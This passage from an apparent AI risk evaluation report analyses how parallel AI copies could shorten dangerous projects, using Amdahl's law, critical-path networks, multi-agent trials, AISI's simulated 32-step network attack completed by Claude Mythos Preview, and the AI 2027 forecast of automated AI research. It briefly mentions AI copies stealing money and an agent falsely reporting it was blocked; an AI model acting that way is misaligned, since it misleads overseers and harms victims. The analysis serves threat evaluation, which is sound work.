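Few people have worked on the projects that worry evaluators most. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that biological risk lacks the historical data available for cyberattacks, and that panels need both biosecurity experts and people who know biological weapons. It also recommends calibration training and structured ways of recording disagreement. Experts on cyberattacks are easier to find, but only nine of the 43 people Murray and colleagues approached took part.

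Some of the people who know most can't speak freely because of secrecy laws or agreements with employers. If an expert keeps quiet about a faster route, the calculated minimum time will be too long. An expert asked about the whole project's shortest time might be able to say that the calculated minimum looks too long without explaining why, though secrecy rules may forbid even that.

Using AI models in place of scarce experts would save time but could hide uncertainty. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. Its probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The five simulated specialists also disagreed less than the real ones did, but their agreement is weak evidence because one model wrote all five sets of answers.

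Detailed answers may also be dangerous. A list of tasks and the fastest way to do each would help an attacker plan, and the critical path would show where extra resources save the most time. Forethought's interviewers promised anonymity and avoided sensitive details, but an evaluator studying a weapons project needs some of those details to judge whether one task must wait for another.

One solution is for a small group with security clearance to hold the task descriptions and give everyone else only code names, durations and the links between tasks. Each specialist could then answer questions about one part of the project. This limits how much any one person learns, but makes it harder to notice a shortcut that spans several parts. A cleared reviewer should see the whole network to look for these shortcuts. The evaluator could publish the minimum time and the range of expert opinion without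 the task list, but outsiders couldn't then check whether the network omits a faster route.

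## What finished projects and timed trials show

Expert estimates are easier to trust if they fit the times that real teams have achieved. But a finished project gives only an upper limit on the minimum time. If one team completed the seven tasks in 30 weeks, another might still do it in 20. To estimate the minimum itself, an evaluator has to compare teams of different sizes and work out how far the time would fall if the team kept growing.

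### Working backwards from one speedup

Amdahl's formula predicts a speedup from a serial share. An evaluator who has observed a speedup can use the same formula to estimate the share. If N workers finish S times as fast as one, then 1/S = e + (1 − e)/N, and solving for e gives

e = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

This is the Karp-Flatt formula, named after computer scientists Alan Karp and Horace Flatt. If ten workers finish a project four times as fast as one, the sequential fraction e is (0.25 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.17, and the speedup ceiling is 6.

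The estimate depends on how well the lone worker worked. *Parallel Optimization* (2026), a text on parallel computing, measures speedup against the fastest available program for a single processor. For a project, the equivalent is one worker using the best plan for working alone. Suppose ten workers take 10 weeks, a well-organised lone worker takes 40 and a badly organised one takes 50. Comparing the team with the badly organised worker gives a speedup of 5 instead of 4, which lowers e to 0.11 and raises the ceiling from 6 to 9. This error is cautious because it overstates how useful many copies are.

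The formula can also be far off for a project network. Two workers finish the seven-task example 1.67 times as fast as one, which gives an e of 0.2 and a ceiling of 5, but the true ceiling is 1.67. With three workers the project still takes 30 weeks, but e rises to 0.4. With ten workers e is 0.56, and it approaches the true serial fraction of 0.6 as the team grows.

Here e rises only because the extra workers have nothing to do. Programmers often read a rising e as a sign that coordination is taking more and more time, but in this case it takes none. As long as coordination takes no time and nobody sits idle while a task is ready, e can't exceed the true serial fraction, because Amdahl's formula then gives the minimum speedup. The estimated ceiling is therefore either exactly right or too high, which is the safe direction. Time spent on coordination raises e and so lowers the estimated ceiling.

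### Fitting a curve to two team sizes

Project records seldom include a one-worker time, because nobody builds a ship or a chemical plant alone. Times at two levels of resources are enough if the evaluator assumes that

time = A + B/N

Here N is the level of resources, A is the time that more resources don't shorten, and B is the part that they divide evenly. If one project took t₁ and another took t₂ with r times the resources, then

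A = (r × t₂ − t₁) / (r − 1)

Few dangerous projects have been done twice at different sizes, but modelled times can illustrate the method in place of records. For the nuclear weapons project, the modelled time is 338 weeks at a basic level of resources and 260 weeks with twice as much of everything. A is then 2 × 260 − 338, or 182 weeks. The ceiling on speedup is 338/182, or 1.86, relative to the team that takes 338 weeks, not to a single worker.

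A small change in the second time makes a large difference:

| Time with doubled resources (weeks) | A (weeks) | Ceiling over the baseline team |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 162 | 2.09 |
| 260 | 182 | 1.86 |
| 270 | 202 | 1.67 |

A week of error in the first time moves A by one week, and a week of error in the second moves it by two. Real finishing times differ by far more than ten weeks for reasons unrelated to resources, such as bad weather or a poor manager. Comparing teams with very different resources makes A less sensitive to such errors. If one team had ten times the resources of the other, a week of error in the better-resourced team's time would move A by only 1.1 weeks, and a week of error in the other team's time would move it by 0.1.

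The fitted curve may also have the wrong shape. In the later study by Brown and colleagues, the nuclear project took 260 weeks even with unlimited resources. If the two studies' networks are equivalent, the true minimum is 260 weeks and the ceiling over the baseline is only 1.3. In that case the fit puts the minimum 78 weeks too low, because on the fitted curve every further increase in resources saves some time, whereas tasks stop getting shorter once they reach their minimum durations. This error is on the cautious side, but it could be detected only because researchers were able to rerun a model with unlimited resources, which nobody can do with a finished project.

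Besides doubling the workers, doubling all resources provides twice as much money, energy, material and equipment, some of which shortens tasks that extra workers could not. If 50 of the 78 weeks saved came from equipment and materials, and only 28 from labour, doubling the workers alone would cut the project to 310 weeks, A would be 282 weeks and the ceiling would be 1.20. This is closer to the situation of someone with many AI copies but no extra equipment. If the copies could earn or steal the money for more equipment, the higher ceiling would apply.

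### Why one speedup has many explanations

When a team is slower than its size suggests, some of its work may have had to wait for other work, or its members may have spent their time coordinating. Lin and colleagues allow for both by adding a term to Amdahl's formula. If s is the serial share and u is the share of the team's effort left over after coordination, then

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/(uN))

One observed speedup can't determine both s and u. Every row in this table fits ten workers who finish four times as fast as one:

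| Serial share (s) | Effort left after coordination (u) | Speedup ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 100% | 6 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 48% | 20 |
| 0 | 40% | none |

The Karp-Flatt formula always gives the top row, which assumes that coordination takes no time. Of these explanations, it gives the lowest ceiling, so it is the least cautious. If the real cause was poor coordination, a better-organised team could go well past the estimated ceiling.

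Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a real case, a recruiting system reported by Anthropic in which a central agent directs three specialised ones. The system cut the time to configure a recruiting centre from over a week to under 72 hours. If these are taken as seven days and three days, the speedup is 2.33. With three workers and no effort lost to coordination, the serial share would be 0.14 and the maximum speedup 7. But the speedup would also be 2.33 if there were no serial work and coordination used up 22% of the effort, and then there would be no maximum. Lin and colleagues call the model "non-identifiable" from a single ratio and dismiss solving it for one set of values as "unfalsifiable storytelling". They say a real calibration would have to measure the parallel share and the coordination efficiency independently.

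Observing several team sizes would separate the two causes if u stayed the same at every size. Time plotted against 1/N would then form a straight line, and its height at 1/N = 0 would be the serial part. But u usually falls as teams grow. If communicating with each teammate takes 1% of an agent's time, the figure used earlier for the model in *Avalon-M1*, ten agents who all talk to one another have 91% of their time left for the task, and twenty have 81%. Even if a project has no serial work, fitting A + B/N to these two teams' times gives a serial share of 0.014 and a ceiling of about 74, which a team with a better structure could exceed.

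*Avalon-M1* also separates time spent communicating from work wasted because it was duplicated or badly divided, neither of which can be seen in a total finishing time. The two interact, since more communication can prevent duplicated work.

Timing coordination directly is better than inferring it, but an evaluator would also have to record why each agent was waiting. *MPAC* counts an agent as coordinating whenever it is waiting for another agent, going back and forth with questions, or redoing work after a conflict. Some of that waiting might come from a hard dependency, which no coordination method can remove.

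Teams may also do more work than a single agent would. *CodeCRDT* (2025) compared AI agents writing code in parallel with agents working in sequence on six programming tasks. The parallel agents wrote 82 to 189% more code, which made some of their runs slower overall. Per character of code, they were 11 to 52% faster on five of the six tasks.

Extra work of this kind can make a project look much more serial than it is. Suppose the ten workers who finished four times as fast had done twice as much work as necessary. If they could drop the unnecessary half and keep the same pace, they would finish eight times as fast. The Karp-Flatt value would fall from 0.17 to 0.03, and the ceiling would rise from 6 to 36.

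### What the history of the Manhattan Project leaves open

Historical records cover projects much longer than any trial of AI agents, but even a project's starting date can be unclear. The first nuclear test took place in July 1945. An evaluator could start the clock at several points:

| Starting point | Time to the first test |
|---|---|
| Scientists discover nuclear fission, December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
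| President Roosevelt approves uranium research, October 1939 | 5 years 9 months |
| The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District, August 1942 | 2 years 11 months |

The longest figure is more than twice the shortest. The relevant one depends on what a new team would already know. Much of the work before 1942 was research whose results are now public, so a later project could skip it. The latest starting point gives the most cautious figure of the three, but even that includes time people spent learning which methods would work.

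Some of the delays in project records had nothing to do with the work. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official US history, describes how Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939 about the possibility of a bomb. Roosevelt was preoccupied with events in Europe, and more than two months passed before he met the adviser who brought him the letter. He worried at that meeting about finding the money, and did not agree to explore atomic energy until the next morning. An evaluator who copied these dates into a network would lengthen the critical path by two months that another team could avoid. Gosling also describes a scientific question that researchers in 1940 could not settle until someone had produced samples to test. That wait was a hard dependency, at least for a team that could not look up the answer.

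A project's dates alone don't show whether a later task depended on an earlier one. A team may have done two tasks in sequence because it could afford only one at a time, because secrecy kept one group from seeing another's results, or because its leaders wanted to see a small version work before paying for a large one.

The Manhattan Project also developed several production methods side by side because its leaders did not know which would succeed, so the total labour includes work on rival methods. A single worker with the same goal would probably have tried the most promising method first and might never have started the others. Dividing all the recorded labour by the length of the critical path would therefore overstate the speedup ceiling, for the same reason that taking both numbers from the more laborious of two routes would.

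Most wartime nuclear projects have no finishing time to record. Gosling mentions work in six countries, and only the American project produced a weapon before the war ended. Germany occupied France in 1940, and Britain lacked the resources for a full programme while fighting for its survival. German scientists studied fission, but their government never formed a coherent strategy. In Japan, shortages kept the research from being a high priority. The Soviet Union did not test a weapon until 1949.

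A collection that contains only finished projects makes success look more likely than it was and may make the typical project look faster. Both errors are on the side of caution because they overstate the danger. But an abandoned project may have completed some steps faster than any finished one, and including those times would lower the calculated minimum. Evaluators should therefore collect the times of individual steps from failed projects too. The lack of data on successful projects that remain secret is a more serious gap, since one of them could be the fastest of all.

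### Base rates from real project networks

If many kinds of project had similar serial fractions, an evaluator could start from a typical value and adjust it. Researchers who study project schedules have a measure that looks suitable. Mario Vanhoucke of Ghent University and his colleagues describe networks with a serial/parallel indicator:

(m − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tasks and m is the number of tasks in the longest chain. The indicator is 0 if all tasks can run at once and 1 if they form a single chain. In the seven-task example, the longest chain has four tasks, so the indicator is 3/6, or 0.5.

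The serial fraction of the same network is 0.6. It differs from the indicator because the indicator counts tasks and ignores how long they take. The indicator also depends on how finely the planner divides the work. If the planner splits A into four one-week tasks that must follow one another, the network has ten tasks and a longest chain of seven. The indicator rises to 0.67, while the serial fraction stays at 0.6 because no duration or dependency has changed.

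Vanhoucke's group has also assembled a database of real project schedules. To get a useful base rate from such data, an evaluator would have to ignore the published indicator and divide the length of each project's critical path by its total work. The result would probably still overstate how much of the work had to be done in sequence, because planned schedules include discretionary links. Ordinary commercial projects may also have little in common with the project the evaluator is worried about.

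In computing, an estimate can depend heavily on which programs are used for comparison. According to *Parallel Optimization*, about 10% of the running time of typical applications can't be parallelised, which limits the speedup to a factor of 10. But in Gustafson's three scientific programs, the serial part took less than 0.001% of the time one processor would need for the whole program, which puts the limit above 100,000. An evaluator who relied on the typical value would have underestimated the limit for those programs by a factor of more than 10,000.

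### A controlled trial with teams of AI agents

A trial avoids many of these problems because the researchers choose the network and can run the same project with different numbers of workers. Mieczkowski and colleagues did this with their teams of one to five AI agents. They used three sets of twenty subtasks: a library of mathematical functions, a program that analyses sales data, and one that draws graphics. Each subtask was to write one function in its own file. The researchers ran every combination of model, team size and dependency structure five times and measured the time from start to finish.

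They compared the results with Amdahl's formula, using parallel shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If every subtask takes equally long, the formula gives lower figures than the networks allow:

| Version | Longest chain (of 20 subtasks) | Amdahl's figure for five agents | Highest possible speedup for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

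In the mixed version, for example, one agent can work through the chain of ten while the others do the ten independent subtasks. The team finishes in the time it takes to do ten subtasks, while a single agent would have to do all twenty, so the speedup is 2 instead of 1.67.

Most of the measured speedups stayed below Amdahl's figures. Those figures are not an upper limit for these networks, although Mieczkowski and colleagues call them a clear bound on what teams can gain. A team can be close to Amdahl's figure and still be well short of the speedup the dependencies allow. The results are therefore better evidence of coordination costs than of a limit that better teams could not pass.

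A second experiment changed only how the teams divided the work. Instead of receiving assigned subtasks, the agents chose their own and discussed them with their teammates. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files, claimed the same subtask or started a function that depended on one not yet written. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

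Both experiments used the same subtasks and dependencies, so the difference in speed can't come from the serial fraction. An evaluator who had seen only the self-organising teams could have noticed that something other than serial work was slowing them down. Whenever a team is slower than one worker, the Karp-Flatt formula gives an e above 1, and no project can be more than 100% serial. But the assigned teams' speedup of 1.36 would have looked ordinary for a fairly serial project.

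Self-organising teams did have one advantage. Agents that finished early could take over subtasks from slower ones, so the typical wait for the slowest agent in a round was 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds when subtasks were assigned. A team that assigned subtasks but let early finishers take over from slower agents might do better than either kind of team.

The trial's dependencies were also less strict than they look. The software stopped agents from claiming a subtask until they had marked all earlier ones in its chain as complete. But the researchers had specified each function's exact inputs and outputs in advance, so an agent could write a later function before the earlier ones existed. In one run, an agent repeatedly reported that it was blocked on subtask 5 when the code for subtasks 6 to 16 was already written and passing its tests. So the agents could do some of the "serial"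 work early, and the chain mainly limited when they could mark it as complete.

That run is a reason for caution about dangerous projects too. If a good specification can replace the result of an earlier task, many copies can start the later tasks at once, and a chain that looks like 16 steps may be much shorter.

The researchers excluded runs that took too many rounds and repeated each up to twice. This happened only to self-organising teams, with 91 retries across the three models. Those teams' speedups would probably have looked worse if all the slow runs had counted. The agents also reported when a subtask was complete, and the system did not independently check that the tests passed, so the recorded time ends when the agents said they were done.

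Adding agents to sequential work can reduce quality as well as speed. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites tests on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark with strictly sequential tasks, in which every multi-agent arrangement scored 39 to 70% below a single agent. Each handover takes time, and the next agent may receive only an incomplete summary of the information the previous agent had. But these results don't set a minimum time for an attacker, who can use one agent for the sequential part.

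### Counting steps on the critical path

Developers of AI agents have started to measure critical paths directly. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an "agent swarm" in which a main agent creates subagents and gives them tasks to do in parallel. Kimi's website defines the swarm's critical steps as

critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

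Suppose the main agent takes 2 steps in one stage and its three subagents take 5, 8 and 20. The stage has 35 total steps and 22 critical steps. Dividing the first number by the second gives a speedup of 1.59. If the main agent adds a fourth subagent that repeats the 20-step search, the total rises to 55 and the speedup to 2.5, but the stage doesn't finish any sooner.

Moonshot's developers trained the main agent with rewards for running tasks in parallel and for making sure subagents finish. They reduced these rewards to zero during training so that the agent would not create useless subagents to earn them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the company has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

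Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, applied the same measure to several versions of an agent swarm on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult questions that require web research. All the versions below started from the same model:

| Training | Correct answers | Critical steps per question | Speedup in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 |
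| Main agent only | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 |
| All agents, same credit for each | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 |
| All agents, credit according to usefulness | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

The inverse of each speedup is the ratio of critical steps to total steps, which ranges here from 0.58 to 0.74. This ratio has the same form as the serial fraction, but it describes how these agents organised their work, which is not necessarily the best way. Training cut the critical path by 39.5% on the same questions, from 403 steps to 244. Another model in the same setup, Qwen3.8-Max, needed only 159 critical steps and answered almost as many questions correctly. An evaluator who measured the version before training and treated its 403 steps as the minimum would have set that minimum far too high.

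The speedup can also rise while the critical path gets longer. Training only the main agent raised the speedup from 1.35 to 1.42 but added 19 critical steps and lowered accuracy. Wu and colleagues warn that redundant subagents can inflate the speedup, and that it does not measure actual time saved because it leaves out communication and differences in how long each tool takes.

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured time instead of steps. Their benchmark has 400 tasks of eight kinds, including web searches, file downloads and long mathematical problems. They compared ten models as the main agent and recorded the average number of subagents running at once, which they call the parallelism rate. They also calculated a parallelism gain, which is the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the elapsed time of the run.

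Running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. The gain does not compare a team with a real single agent. If two subagents each spend 10 minutes on the same search, the calculation counts 20 minutes of work done in 10, a gain of 2, although one agent could have finished in the same 10 minutes. This duplication makes copies look more useful than they are. But if subagents spend much of the run waiting for calls to start, the gain is low because of delays that a better system could fix.

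Changing how agents work together can cut the time a task takes to far below what was first measured. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a system to avoid delays on its critical path and to stop once further discussion between agents was unlikely to help. On a set of school mathematics problems, it took 11.7 seconds per problem, while the system it was based on took 48.1 seconds with about the same accuracy. At least three quarters of the original time was therefore avoidable. A single direct answer from the model took 5.4 seconds but was correct less often.

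### From short tasks to long projects

These trials show that dependencies limit what extra agents can add, and that the way agents organise themselves can change the completion time by a factor of two or more. But they give little evidence about the serial fraction of a project that takes months, because the researchers chose the dependencies in the programming trial and the other benchmarks use problems that agents can finish in one run. None of them includes a six-week delivery or a physical process that nobody can speed up.

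Task size also affects how much coordination seems to slow a team. If an agent needs one minute to read its teammates' messages before a two-minute subtask, it spends a third of its time on coordination. Before a two-day subtask, the same minute is negligible. A short trial can therefore make large teams look less useful than they would be on a long project, which is an unsafe error. Long projects lose time in other ways, such as changing plans and joining parts that do not fit, but an evaluator can't assume that these delays will offset the error.

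*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to a long project. Swarms of agents worked on a problem in the physics of quantum materials and could see and build on each other's findings. In all six campaigns with fixed boundaries, the swarm overtook the better of two isolated agents within hours. One team of five agents reached its best result through five successive improvements made by four of its members.

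Those five improvements are the path that succeeded, and they may not all belong to the critical path. Some may have depended on earlier ones, but in other cases the agents may have tried an easier method first. An agent that knew the final method from the start might have skipped several steps. The comparison does not measure a speedup either, because five agents did more work than two, and an isolated agent might never have reached the same result.

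A more useful trial for an evaluator would use a harmless project that takes several weeks and has a network drawn by experts. Teams of different sizes would try to finish it as quickly as possible, free to reorder the tasks and look for other routes. If no team beat the minimum time calculated from the network, the experts' network would be somewhat more credible. If one did, the evaluator would know that the network contained an unnecessary link, an overestimated task time or a missing route, and could look for the same mistake in the network for the dangerous project.

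## Projects whose steps are not known in advance: intrusion and AI research

The critical-path method needs a complete list of tasks, each of which happens once. It can't handle loops, because a task that led back to one of its own predecessors would have to finish before it could start. People who break into computer networks or do AI research rarely work from such a list. They often learn the next step only by finishing the last one, they repeat steps that fail, and they abandon approaches that don't work. A record of this work can look like one long chain even if many copies could have done most of it at the same time.

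### Branches and loops

GERT (Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique), which the engineer Alan Pritsker introduced in 1966, extends project networks to work whose steps are not known in advance. A GERT task can end in several ways, each with its own probability, and the outcome determines what happens next. An outcome may lead back to an earlier task, creating a loop. Where several chains meet, the next task can start when all of them have finished, as in PERT, or as soon as the first one has.

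Suppose the team in the seven-task example tests the result of E. The test takes no time and fails a quarter of the time. After a failure the team has to redo B and E, which takes 22 weeks, and then test again. If q is the chance of failure at every test, the average number of repeats is q/(1 − q), which is one third here, so

average length = 30 + 22 × 0.25/0.75 = 37.3 weeks

The loop raises the project's average length to 37.3 weeks but does not change the shortest possible time. E passes its first test three times out of four, and the project then ends in week 30, so an evaluator who took the average as the minimum would usually be wrong.

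Extra copies can avoid most of the loop. Three groups of copies could each produce a version of B and E from the start. If the versions fail independently, all three fail only one time in 64, and the average length drops to 30.3 weeks. A single copy needs 57.3 weeks on average, including repeats, so the speedup is 1.89, compared with 1.67 for the network without a loop. Rework can therefore make extra copies more useful, though they would not help in this way if the team had to learn from a failed test before making a better version.

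It also matters how far back a loop sends the worker. Liang notes that a worker who is 99% reliable at each step has only a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If every error sends the worker back to the beginning, finishing takes 173 steps on average, compared with 101 if the worker can repeat just the failed step. But if ten copies start at once, there is a 99% chance that at least one finishes in 100 steps without an error. The 73 extra steps in the lone worker's average come from chance errors, so they don't belong in an estimate of the critical path.

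### Repeated tries

Much research and intrusion consists of trying things until one works. Suppose each try takes one round, such as a day or a week, and succeeds with a probability p of 0.05, whatever happened before. One worker needs 1/p, or 20, rounds on average. If N copies each make an independent try in every round, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given round is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the average number of rounds is

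1 / (1 − 0.95^N)

| Copies | Chance of success in each round | Average rounds | Speedup | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 8.0 | 25 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.01 | 19.9 | 101 |

A lone worker needs 20 rounds on average. Even the luckiest team needs one round, which is the critical path, so the speedup can't exceed 20.

If a log shows twenty failed attempts in a row, the evaluator has to find out whether each attempt depended on the result of the one before. If so, the chain was at least twenty rounds long. If the attempts were independent, the chain was one round long, and the worker made them one at a time only because there was nobody else to make them.

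A project may contain several searches in sequence. If it contains five, each like the one above, a lone worker needs 100 rounds on average and a hundred copies need about five. No number of copies can finish in fewer than five rounds, because each search starts from the result of the one before.

Even when each try uses the last result, the method may require that order when the problem does not. Suppose a team has to find the right setting among about a million possible values, and each test shows whether the right value is higher or lower. A lone worker tests the middle value, discards half the range and repeats, which takes 20 rounds. With 1,023 copies of that worker, the team can test evenly spaced values all at once, cut the range to 1/1,024 of its size each round and finish in two rounds. This takes about a hundred times as many tests but is ten times as fast. An evaluator who studied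 only the lone worker's method would conclude that each test has to wait for the one before it.

These figures assume that the tries are independent. Suppose instead that the model cannot solve half of the problems and has a 0.1 chance of solving each of the others on any given try. The average chance of success on a first try is still 0.05, but a hundred tries succeed in only half of cases instead of 99.4%, and further tries add almost nothing. Assuming independence is cautious here because it overstates how useful many copies are.

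### Models of an attacker's schedule

Some researchers have modelled intrusions as projects with a critical path. Zheng and Albert (2019), in *Interdiction models for delaying adversarial attacks against critical information technology infrastructure*, consider several attackers who each want to complete an attack as soon as possible. A defender with a limited budget chooses protective measures to delay them as much as possible. In one version, the defender does not know exactly how long each measure will delay an attack.

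Zheng (2017), in *Models and Algorithms for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the full mathematics of a model of this type. Each attacker has a network of steps without loops, and each step has a fixed duration t. If the defender picks a measure that covers the step, it takes d longer. For a step that leads from stage i to stage j,

time of j ≥ time of i + t + d

with d left out if no chosen measure covers the step. A stage is complete only when every step leading into it is complete. Zheng and Albert describe the attackers as looking for a critical path, but in Zheng's model they have no route to choose. They must complete every step, and their fastest finish is the length of the longest path. The model also puts no limit on how many steps an attacker can work on at once, so this finish is T∞, the time with unlimited workers.

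Some steps that are given fixed durations may be searches, which can be divided among many attackers. Zheng notes that finding and exploiting a weakness may take months or years. Suppose an attacker makes one try a week and each try succeeds with a probability of 0.05, so the step takes 20 weeks on average. Listing it in the network as a 20-week task would make it look indivisible, although a hundred copies of the attacker working in parallel could finish it in about a week.

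Zheng also reports that security teams usually draw such networks by hand, which is tedious and error-prone, and that the networks grow exponentially as the description of the system gets more detailed. A hand-drawn network will therefore probably miss some routes.

Peper (2025), in *Scheduling Mitigations to Protect Critical Infrastructure under Resource Constraints*, compares attackers who must complete every step with attackers who need only one route. In a small made-up example, two attackers faced the same networks under both assumptions. The table gives their weighted average finishing time, in periods, against three defensive plans:

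| Defensive plan | Attackers must complete every step | Attackers need one route |
|---|---|---|
| General protection | 57.5 | 34.5 |
| Designed against attackers who need every step | 58 | 34.5 |
| Designed against attackers who need one route | 52 | 36 |

The assumption about the attackers changed the finishing time by at least 16 periods, compared with at most six for the choice of plan. Under the general plan, an evaluator who wrongly assumed that every step was necessary would set the minimum time 67% too high. The size of the error would differ in other networks, but it can only make the estimate too high, which is the unsafe direction, because the shortest route through a network is never longer than the longest.

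If attackers know the network, one copy can take the shortest route as well as a thousand can. More copies help when the attackers don't know which routes lead to the goal, because the copies can try several at once.

Peper also lets attackers and defenders work at the same time. A protective measure delays an attacker only if it is in place before the attacker reaches the step it covers, so a fast attacker can avoid delays that would hold up a slow one. For example, a measure that adds four weeks to a step but isn't installed until week 10 would delay an attacker who reaches the step in week 12, but not one who reaches it in week 8. An evaluator who takes durations from past intrusions has to leave out delays that faster attackers would avoid.

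### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AISI has built a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, to test whether AI models can carry out a long attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours by AISI's reckoning, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model's improvement on multi-step attacks significant.

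Having 32 steps doesn't mean that all 32 must be done in sequence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that the steps fall into nine milestones. Suppose one person needs 20 hours for all the steps and each takes equally long, 37.5 minutes. If each step has to wait for the one before, the critical path is 20 hours and extra copies working at that person's speed can't help. If only the milestones have to be done in order, and the steps within each can be done at the same time, the critical path is nine steps, or 5.6 hours, and the speedup ceiling is 3.6.

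Steps of unequal length widen the range. If one step took 12 of the 20 hours, the critical path would be at least 12 hours, however the other steps were arranged. But if those 12 hours were mostly a search, many copies working in parallel could shorten the step. The 20 hours are an upper limit on the critical path for people who work at the speed the institute assumed, but they don't set a lower limit.

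The amount of text a model processes does not show how long the work took either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A model could use the same number of tokens in one long sequence or across many copies running at once, and the single sequence would take much longer.

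The success rate is more directly useful because it helps estimate what repeated attempts could achieve. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, and ten copies each attack an identical network, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and three successes would be reasonably consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is only about 50%.

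The success rate can also change quickly. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can change its estimates noticeably, even without a new release. An evaluator who used April's success rate for the rest of a deployment window might expect repeated attempts to take longer to succeed than they would.

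The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. On a real network, a failed attempt could alert the defenders and make the next one harder, so parallel attempts on one target would not be independent. An attacker might also slow down to avoid notice, but an evaluator should not count that delay towards the minimum time because it is optional.

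### The dispute over AI 2027

For AI research, the argument has centred on AI 2027, a forecast from 2025 in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Its authors first estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next. They then estimated how much faster research would go with the help of AI. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, gives their median estimates, which fill the first three columns of this table:

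| Milestone already reached | Pace of research compared with people alone | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Years at that pace | Years if 1% of the work stays at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that can do any coding task in AI research | 5 times | 3.4 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| An AI that can do the job of the best AI researcher | 25 times | 19 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| An AI vastly better at AI research than the best person | 250 times | 95 | 0.38 | 1.33 |

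The last two columns assume that the pace does not rise between milestones. Adding medians gives only a rough total, but at the forecast's pace the three stages together take about 1.8 years. If 1% of the work stayed at human speed and AI did the rest at that pace, the stages would take about 3 years. Most of the difference comes from the last stage, where 1% of 95 years is almost a year.

Newman argued that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every part of research. The work includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, some of which will be harder to automate than others. In the discussion below his essay, he gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI cannot speed up ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at human speed, and research can go at most 100 times as fast.

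One commenter replied that the milestones already rule this out, because an AI that can do the job of the best researcher must be able to do whatever would otherwise hold the research up. It would also be about 30 times as fast as a person. Even if it were no better than people at Newman's ten activities and extra copies didn't help with them, that 1% of the work would go 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

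One of the forecast's authors broadly agreed with this reading of the milestones. The AI could be only slightly worse than people, and only at a few activities, because it has to do the whole job 30 times as fast. Newman conceded that his statements about Amdahl's law came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones. He still doubted the estimates of how long it would take to reach them, because research may need a wider range of skills than the term "AI researcher" suggests.

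The reply answers an objection about work that AI can't do, but even an AI that can do everything a researcher does has to wait for the result of one experiment before designing another that depends on it. The commenter accepted that the computing power available for experiments could be a serious limit, and argued that the case against very large speedups has to rest on that limit. Another commenter pointed out that people have to install and repair the machines that train AI models, and that parts can take a long time to arrive.

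The forecast also answers Amdahl's law by arguing that AI could choose better experiments. It considers an AI that excels at choosing experiments but does nothing to speed up running them, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to 2, but good choices also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a project runs ten one-week experiments in sequence, and someone with better judgement would have skipped six of them. The chain shrinks from ten weeks to four, although no experiment runs any faster.

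How much judgement could save is uncertain. The same commenter guessed that the typical employee of an AI company gets a tenth as much out of computing power as the best one. An AI two such gaps ahead of the best employee would get 100 times as much out of it as that employee does. This extends a guessed trend well beyond human ability, and no one has measured whether the trend continues. Newman expected AI to become good at choosing experiments only late in its development. One of the forecast's authors disagreed and saw early signs that AI could already do some of this.

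### Three companies with different amounts of time

A thought experiment from 2025 tries to judge the value of faster researchers without a list of tasks. It compares three imaginary AI companies that have the same total amount of computing to spend:

| Company | Researchers | Working time | Quality of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | None above the present median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | About a year | The usual mix |
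| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | About 50 years | All world-class |

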